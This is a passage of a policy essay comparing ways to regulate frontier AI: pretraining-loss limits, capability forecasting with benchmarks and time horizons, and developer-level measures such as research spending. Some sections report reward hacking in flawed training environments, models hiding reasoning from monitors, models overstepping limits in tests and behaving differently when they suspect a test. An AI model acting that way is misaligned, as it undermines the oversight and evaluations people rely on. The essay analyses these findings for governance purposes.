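A regulator who watched only pretraining loss would have seen little change at OpenAI during the years when reasoning models arrived. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, notes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Loss started falling quickly again with GPT-5.3.

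The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that part of the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but grants it is possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out data set is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one is harder to guess, and GPT-4o's loss would look worse than it should unless OpenAI corrected for the change.

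Pachocki also concedes that loss does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at a loss of 0.91 or 0.76, a point Mowshowitz quotes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz adds that the jump in mathematics may have had other causes, since almost everything about the models was improving at once. A regulator can therefore infer from a forecast of 0.69 that a model will probably be stronger than any before it, but not whether to prepare for biological weapons, cyberattacks or something else.

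The choice of test text makes this worse, because a model can predict one kind of text well and another badly. OpenAI's figures come from code. Adding a large collection of virology papers to the training data might make a model considerably more dangerous while leaving its loss on company code almost unchanged. Even on broader text, the average loss depends mostly on common strings, so rare specialist knowledge barely changes it. Google DeepMind researchers also caution, according to PYMNTS, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

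The last weakness on his list is that the floor is unknown. As models approach it, loss falls more slowly, although each small drop may bring a larger gain in ability. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 then closes 38% of the remaining gap (0.06 of 0.16). If the floor is 0.40, the same improvement closes only 17%. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so developers cannot space a series of limits evenly by difficulty or by danger. The disagreement over DeepMind's curve suggests that the floor will be hard to estimate.

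### Comparing one company with another

A single limit on loss works only if every model's loss is measured on the same scale. Models from different companies, and sometimes from the same company, split text into tokens differently. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so two equally good models can have different losses per token on the same text.

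Bits per byte removes this difference by spreading the loss over the length of the original text:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × average bytes per token).

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.80 per token with tokens that average four bytes, and model B has a loss of 0.62 with tokens that average three. Model A is slightly the better predictor despite its much higher loss per token, because its loss converts to 0.80 / (0.693 × 4) = 0.289 bits per byte, while B's converts to 0.62 / (0.693 × 3) = 0.298.

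The conversion does not help when companies test on different texts. They would have to agree on a shared text that none of them had trained on, and somebody would have to keep it secret, because a developer could lower its loss by training on it. A shared text would also favour companies whose training data resembled it.

Microsoft has shown that different developers' pretraining losses can be compared directly in at least one case. Mustafa Suleyman, its head of AI, reported that its MAI-2 Base model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the data and uses the same tokenizer, so the figures are on the same scale. Suleyman calls this access a special case. He expects that wider comparisons will need other test sets and may need to measure loss in bits per byte.

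Microsoft's model also shows how much easier compute is for outsiders to estimate. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) says the company trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. Any reader can roughly estimate compute from those two figures, but only someone with both the model and OpenAI's code can measure the 0.819.

Anthropic's figures are on a different scale from OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Because the scales differ, these figures don't show that Fable 5.2 is three times as good a predictor as GPT-6.2 Astra. Percentage changes are somewhat safer to compare because they cancel out differences in units, though not differences in test data. Anthropic's loss fell by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's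 fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to Astra. Both fell much faster in 2026.

### Kaplan's counterexamples

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in his reply to Pachocki. Both men want to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and Kaplan calls Pachocki's disclosure valuable. Kaplan's main evidence against a limit is that reinforcement learning can greatly strengthen a model without changing its loss.

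His leading example is the four OpenAI models in the opening section's table. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score very differently on Anthropic's version of a capability index, while GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and a lower score than o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3. IT之家 reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

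The rank correlation for the four OpenAI models was only about 0.2, but it depends heavily on which models Kaplan chose. It rises to 0.87 without GPT-4.5, and to 0.62 if GPT-6.2 Astra (loss 0.761, score 176.4) is added to the original four. With only four models, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 without heavy reinforcement learning, while o1 and o3 are reasoning models. Within each pair, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. Loss fails in comparisons between the two pairs. The four cases therefore show that loss can miss a strong model when post-training changes, which is enough for Kaplan's argument, but they provide little evidence about how well loss ranks models with similar post-training.

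Anthropic's other figures support loss much more strongly. 机器之心 gives both a loss and an index score for ten Claude models: the three Sonnets, four released models from 2026 and three unreleased ones. The rank correlation between lower loss and higher score is about 0.98. This also proves little, because newer models have both lower loss and higher scores, and ranking the ten by date alone predicts the order of their scores about as well. To find out what loss adds, researchers would need many models from the same period with different losses and known amounts of reinforcement learning, and companies have not published such a set.

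METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found on 24 November that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, but that the rise in capability index scores had not sped up as much. So a drop of 0.05 in loss does not always bring the same gain in ability.

Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A model with very low loss is at least fairly strong, but a model with higher loss may also be strong if its developer has trained it enough with reinforcement learning. A filter based on loss should therefore rarely flag weak models but miss many strong ones.

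### What a limit would make developers do

Kaplan describes several ways a developer facing a limit could raise its reported loss without weakening the finished product. The developer could change the usual training schedule, which lowers loss by making smaller and smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of pretraining. It could train the model partly on other objectives, or use text diffusion, in which a model learns to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. It could also let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data, so that the model predicts the test data less well.

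A developer could do all of this without making a false statement, and customers would not notice because they never see the base model. A capability index is harder to push down, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or deliberately misreport its results, and auditors would be more likely to catch that. Inspectors inside a company could also find some of the tricks with loss, but they would have to judge whether a particular training schedule was an honest engineering choice. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting such inspectors.

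Kaplan also thinks a limit could make models more dangerous. If developers cannot improve the base model, they will apply more reinforcement learning to a smaller one, perhaps even slipping ordinary next-token prediction into that phase. Anthropic uses thousands of task environments for reinforcement learning. If the reward in one of them is badly designed, heavy training can teach the model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developer intended. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments.

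Kaplan supports the claim that a stronger base model is safer with automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. The audits also compare base models of different sizes, so they don't show what happens if a developer holds the base model fixed and keeps adding reinforcement learning, which is the question that matters for a limit.

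OpenAI worries that a better base model will do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. Kaplan accepts that this is happening, and notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. He argues that monitor models can grow stronger along with the models they watch, and that restricting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted would be the greater danger. But he doesn't measure how well stronger monitors make up for hidden reasoning, nor does Pachocki measure how much a pause in pretraining would improve safety. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measures taken after training.

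## The case for forecasting capabilities from smaller models and past trends

Regulators worry about whether a planned system will be able to help someone make a weapon, attack a power grid or carry out AI research by itself, and neither compute nor loss measures this directly. Supporters of capability forecasting propose estimating such abilities before training and using the estimate to choose precautions. A good forecast would include the gains from post-training, which loss leaves out, and would distinguish a model that is strong in biology from one that is strong in programming.

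Company safety policies often include one part of this approach, capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 developers and finds such thresholds in nine of them. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets one at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act, asks developers to define at least one tier of risk that their models have not reached.

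Forecasting also lets a developer act before the model exists. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, has the developer forecast how much compute would take its models past each threshold. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer writes a safety case, an argument with evidence that the next round of training will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections. A third party must approve the safety case. The developer repeats its full tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, and at least every six months.

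Others would attach duties to broader measures of progress. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for thresholds that mark when automated AI research becomes a severe risk. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources into safer work. Anthropic uses its own version of a capability index in evaluations under its safety policy, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial online summary. Kaplan argues that a developer can hardly lower its index score without selling a worse product, which is also a reason to attach duties to an index instead of to loss.

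### Extrapolating from small training runs

The developer begins by training several small models with the methods it plans to use for the large one. It records each model's loss on the correct answers to a test, and its score on the test. It then fits one curve from model size and data to loss, as in the previous section, and another from loss to score. The second curve is usually S-shaped:

score = floor + range / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

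Here L is the loss, the floor is the score from guessing, the range is how far a model's score can rise above the floor, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k is the steepness.

On a four-option test with a floor of 25%, a range of 70 points, L₀ = 0.8 and k = 10, trial models with losses of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 would score 28%, 33% and 44%. If the developer expects the full model to reach a loss of 0.70, it forecasts a score of 76%. If the loss turns out to be 0.75, the model scores 69%. A modest error in the loss forecast leads to a larger error in the score forecast, at least on the steep part of the curve.

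In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI used small models to forecast how two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, would score on eight multiple-choice tests. The small models had at most 1.3 billion parameters and took about 1% as much compute as the larger ones. The forecasts were within two percentage points of the actual scores on four tests and off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four.

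OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar forecast for a leading model. Researchers predicted GPT-4's success on short programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. They grouped the problems by difficulty, and most of the forecasts were accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But they left out the 15 hardest problems. Small models almost never solve such problems, so there is no trend to extend. A regulator has the same difficulty with dangerous abilities, because often no small model has them.

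### Comparing published models

Outsiders rarely see trial runs, but they can see how released models score on standard benchmarks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses such scores for about 100 models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the researchers could compress each model's results into a few numbers, the first of which captured about 80% of the variation.

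For each family of models, meaning models of different sizes built with the same methods, they fitted a line relating the logarithm of compute to these numbers. Some families got more capability than others from the same compute. A final S-shaped curve related the numbers to scores on the task of interest. To forecast a planned model's score, one estimates its numbers from its compute using its family's line, then converts them to an expected score using the curve.

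Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones. They forecast quite precisely how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks with many steps. However, they started from GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, which nobody had until OpenAI trained the model. A regulator who has only a plan for a model must forecast those scores too, and any errors in them add to the errors in the final forecast.

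In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen measured the errors in forecasting scores from compute. When he extrapolated to models with ten times more compute than those he had fitted, the average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on a collection of hard tasks and 18 points for a single task. If the forecast for a single task is 50%, an actual score of 32% or 68% would not be unusual. This is a serious problem for regulators, who mostly want to know about particular abilities.

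Forecasts can also extend trends over time. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues extended the trend in users' ratings of models and converted the projected ratings into benchmark scores. They expected the best agents to solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by the start of 2026. The best published score at that time was about 81%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast was about six points too high after nearly a year.

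### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark cannot support a long trend, because models soon get almost everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them according to the Epoch AI overview from 2026. Its makers, the research group Epoch AI, borrowed the method from school testing, where it allows comparisons between pupils who sat different exams. They assume that every model has a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and that

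expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty (D = 145.4) but different slopes.

| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

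Epoch AI knows only the scores and has to estimate the rest. If a model scored 80% on ARC-AGI and 52% on WeirdML, the first score would suggest a capability of 152 and the second only 146. The software looks for capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together make all the observed scores plausible, and reports each model's average capability with a 90% interval. No model has to take every test, as long as enough of the tests overlap. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

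The calculation doesn't use compute or release dates, so researchers can compare the index with both. It does depend on the choice of benchmarks, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the index uses each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings. The index is therefore closer to what a model can do in good conditions than to what a typical user gets.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version to measure progress across 179 models. On that version's different scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain at that rate is about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

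Such a trend gives the same answer for every developer. To forecast a particular run, one can split capability into a part due to compute and a part due to methods:

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute and b rises as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate k at about 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at about 0.297. A run a year from now with four times the compute should then gain

0.168 × ln 4 + 0.297 ≈ 0.23 + 0.30 = 0.53 units.

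A planned system with ten times the compute of another should be 0.39 units ahead. But estimates of a year's gain from better methods range from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so uncertainty about the quality of a developer's methods can matter as much as a tenfold difference in compute.

Ho and colleagues also checked what their method would have forecast in September 2024, a date they chose as a hard case. The forecast would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because reasoning models arrived just then. When they fitted a trend line with one bend, the bend fell in April 2024, and progress afterwards was 1.95 times as fast as before.

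Progress at Anthropic has since sped up again. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A forecast made in October 2025 by extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the next year's gain. METR thinks most of the acceleration came from AI helping with research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. An index can therefore show a change that a compute threshold would miss, but only after the change has begun.

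Much of the evidence behind that explanation is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders also see only part of the trend. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single step up, when the company introduced Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could be explained that way.

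A regulator could at least watch for such changes. In simulations, Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But their detector also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no change, so they would use it to decide when to investigate.

### METR's time horizons

METR expresses capability in a unit that is easier to picture, the time a task takes a person. Skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists attempt a set of tasks, and METR averages how long the successful ones take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that links the agent's chance of success to the human time t:

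P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

H is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, known as its 50% time horizon, and s is the steepness. If H is eight hours and s is 0.7, the agent succeeds on a two-hour task 80% of the time, so its 80% time horizon is two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent takes to do it. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. The people are also new to each task, so a "two-hour" task is one that takes a new contractor two hours and would probably take someone who knows the project less time. Most of the tasks are software work with answers that a program can check.

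When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

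Figures this high are uncertain because few tasks are long enough to test them. In February, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. A METR researcher told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to eight or 20 hours. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Errors in these times tend to make the strongest models look better than they are. In March, METR (2026) thought that correcting for them might cut the top horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

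The record of forecasts is mixed. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 27 hours that METR measured in November is much closer to her first forecast, but METR had changed its tasks by then, which makes the comparison less reliable. If the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6 in February had doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached nearly 70 hours by November. Either the February figure was too high or the new tasks are harder for AI than their length suggests.

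### A forecast for May 2027

METR's two November figures are enough for a forecast six months ahead:

27 × 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 27 × 3.17 ≈ 86 hours.

That is a little over two working weeks. The estimate needs an error range for both the starting point and the speed. Because of the problems with long tasks, suppose the 27 hours could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. For the speed, suppose horizons double every seven months at the slowest, which was the pace before 2024, and every two and a half months at the fastest. The uncertainty about speed alone gives a range of 49 to 142 hours.

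The two errors can be combined by measuring both in doublings. The starting point could be off by one doubling and the growth by about 0.8. If the errors are unrelated, together they come to √(1² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.3 doublings, a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for May 2027 is then roughly 35 to 210 hours. If a rule required extra security for models with a horizon of 80 hours, a developer could not tell from this forecast whether a given leading model would need it, but would have good reason to have the security ready.

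The range covers only tasks like METR's, and ordinary work is harder to forecast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By that measure, their 50% horizon is a few hours at most, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. METR also found weaknesses when it added tasks that call for judgment. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

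Still, OpenAI's figures also show rapid growth. Its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Benchmark horizons seem to greatly overstate what agents can do at work, but they also seem to capture the direction of change and perhaps much of its speed.

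### Can abilities appear without warning?

The main objection to all three methods is that a model may gain an ability that no smaller model showed any sign of. Wei and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). On a set of simple arithmetic problems, the smaller GPT-3 models got almost nothing right. Accuracy began to climb steeply only with the 13-billion-parameter version, which was trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A forecast based only on the smaller models would have predicted no improvement.

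Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the chance of error is the same for each token and independent of the others, a steady improvement per token looks like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
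|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the model improves a great deal but its test score barely changes. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jumps in its scores became gradual improvement. They also found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tasks occurred under two scoring rules.

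This helps forecasters, who can follow the smooth measure and calculate when the all-or-nothing score will rise. It is less reassuring about danger, because real-world success is often all or nothing too. An attacker whose ten-step plan fails at the seventh step does not achieve the goal. Longer tasks also magnify forecast errors. On a 100-step task, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time succeeds in 5% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37%.

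Some jumps in performance remain even when the scoring rule is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even under smooth scoring. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published results and found that a simple scaling law fitted well in only 39% of cases.

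Chance is one reason an ability can seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models at each size, varying only their random starting points. On some tasks, some copies learned the ability and others of the same size did not, and the share that learned it rose gradually with size. A developer that trains only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump or none, depending on luck. In such cases, it makes sense to forecast the probability that the large model will have the ability.

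Jumps in ability can also reflect differences in how much models have practiced the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt showed in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025) that jumps fade when every model, including small ones, first gets the same training on that kind of task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues used a similar idea to make forecasts. By fine-tuning small models on a task, they could in some cases predict whether the ability would appear in models with up to four times the compute. METR's template calls for new tests at the same fourfold interval, but OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered a much larger, thousandfold gap. The method also works only for abilities that someone has thought to look for.

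The measuring scale can also produce jumps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 had one of 40 minutes in late 2024, so most of that rise fell within the easier range, unlike the later growth from one hour to many.

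New methods are the hardest surprise to forecast. Earlier trends did not reveal the arrival of reasoning models or the acceleration at Anthropic. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits, so policymakers should expect that risky abilities nobody has yet observed could arrive soon. This favours developers acting some distance below a threshold. The distance should be larger for a single dangerous skill than for an average over many benchmarks, since Owen's errors were 18 points for single tasks and 6 points for the average.

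### A stronger model can behave better

Even a perfect forecast of capability would not show how a model tends to behave. Anthropic tests how often its models overstep their limits in a deliberately weakened test environment. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, while the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding software flaws, did so in 3.1%. A capability index would rank Mythos 5.2 as the greater risk, although this test suggests it is the lesser one.

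The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The rate fell by a factor of about 13, so if people gave the newer model 13 times as many comparable tasks, it would overstep about as many times in total. Each incident could also do more damage, because the model is more capable.

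None of the three forecasting methods predicts such rates. Trial runs show how ability grows with scale, but a developer can strengthen or weaken a model's tendencies late in post-training. This weakens the case for judging the risk of losing control over a system from its forecast capability alone.

The case for forecasting capabilities is stronger when the risk is theft or misuse. Someone who steals a model's weights can train away its good behaviour and keep most of its ability, so good behaviour in the developer's tests offers little protection. A developer that expects its next model to be able to help make a biological weapon needs to have security for the weights in place before training, even if it expects the model to behave well.

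## The case for judging the developer by its spending and research capacity

Some safeguards are jobs for the whole company, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, vetting new employees, guarding research secrets and deciding who may use an unreleased model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulators should therefore choose which developers to cover instead of which models, an approach they call entity-based regulation. The rules would cover any company that spends enough on AI research and would apply to everything risky that it does. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the paper in July 2025. Dean Ball wrote his share before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

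### Why cover the whole developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. American regulators approve drugs one by one, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. They supervise many financial companies at the level of the whole company, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI system's safety likewise depends on what its developer does every day, since hundreds of millions of people may rely on the system while attackers keep finding new ways to subvert it.

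Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a powerful algorithm and build its own system with it, or an insider might sabotage a company's security. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, and a regulator who examined them one at a time might clear both. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological threats and a much weaker model that has it.

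Failures can spread inside a company too. A model with harmful aims might help train its successor, or oversee the systems meant to catch such problems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also see legal advantages in entity-based rules. If a law covered only models with proven dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them. If it covered models above a compute threshold, lawmakers would have to decide what counts. For example, it is unclear whether the law should cover a strong model trained below the threshold using a design discovered by a model above it. Under entity-based rules, nobody has to settle this, because the developer would report regularly on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in whatever it is training, storing or using.

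Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Counting planned spending makes the test usable before development, since a regulator can apply it in January to a model that a company will start training in the autumn. The $1 billion is only an illustration, and they suggest that lawmakers could count spending on compute alone or combine several tests. They expect such a threshold to need fewer updates than a training-compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

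But a test of this kind ranks developers rather than their individual systems. If one company plans a small translation model and a large research agent, the test gives both plans the same flag. A regulator who can examine only one plan needs another criterion to choose which.

### Five measures of a developer

Spending is one of several ways to measure how much research a company can do.

| Measure | When it is known | Who can check it | What it misses |
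|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly research spending | Budget before the year, accounts after it | Financial auditors | Cheap projects; how well the company uses the money |
| Revenue | After customers pay | Financial auditors, tax authorities | Developers with no products yet |
| Total compute held | Often a year or more ahead, from contracts | Chip suppliers and cloud companies | What the chips will do |
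| Share of compute given to research | While the work is under way | An auditor with the company's internal logs | The quality of the research |
| Share of research done by AI | While the work is under way | At present, mostly the developer | How much the AI's work matters |

Anthropic's share filing shows how differently these measures can change. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* compares the first halves of two years. The last row is the outlet's estimate, which is total compute spending minus both the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free access could have cost.

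| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| All compute | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |

Revenue grew almost three times as fast as research compute. Revenue is a reasonable guide to how many people a failure could affect, but it doesn't predict well what a company is about to build. In early 2025, Anthropic's revenue covered only half of its compute bill, and a developer funded by investors may have no revenue.

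Research spending is a more direct measure of the danger, but a $1 billion threshold cannot distinguish among the leading developers. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic's spending on research compute alone would pass $1 billion in less than five weeks.

Total compute gives the longest notice, because a regulator could see a large expansion coming well before any training run. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and the deals in its filing total roughly $800 billion, with some running until 2036. But a developer might use the chips to serve customers instead of training models, and many large owners of chips are not frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, most of it outside the leading laboratories.

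The share of Anthropic's compute given to research rose from about half to about two thirds. Outsiders have to estimate this share because the company treats compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it is divided. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026). Investors will now get regular accounts, but these need not show how much compute goes to research. OpenAI has put off its own share sale, so outsiders know less about its finances.

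The share of research done by AI is the hardest of the five to define. OpenAI's figures for October 2026 vary widely depending on what one counts. Measured by working time, agents do most of the research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Even for a researcher who worked every day, agents would account for 5.7/6.7, or 85%, of the hours.

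Agents' record on work they do unaided is more mixed. They succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 35% of those to launch them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. People still come up with nearly all the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

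The count of agent workdays is easy to misread. In the summer, when there were about three agent workdays per human workday, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that running time is not output. More than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI's researchers also gained a lot of compute over the same period.

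### Why AI-run research may give an earlier warning

Faster research can make the next model stronger without a bigger training run. Suppose a developer trains one model a year with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a year of research normally triples what each operation achieves. The next model will be as strong as one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the old methods. If AI agents double the pace of research, the developer gets two years of improvement in one, a factor of nine, and the next model will be as strong as one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the old methods. The training run is half the American threshold in both cases, so a regulator would see no difference in compute but could notice the change in research months before training starts.

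Something like this may already have happened at Anthropic. METR attributes most of a 1.9-fold acceleration in capability scores there to AI's help with research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI systems doing a growing share of AI development. The company does not think that an AI able to develop its own successor is inevitable, but warns that one could arrive before most institutions are ready.

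The work left to people largely determines how much faster research can go. If agents do a share s of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s).

| Share done by AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
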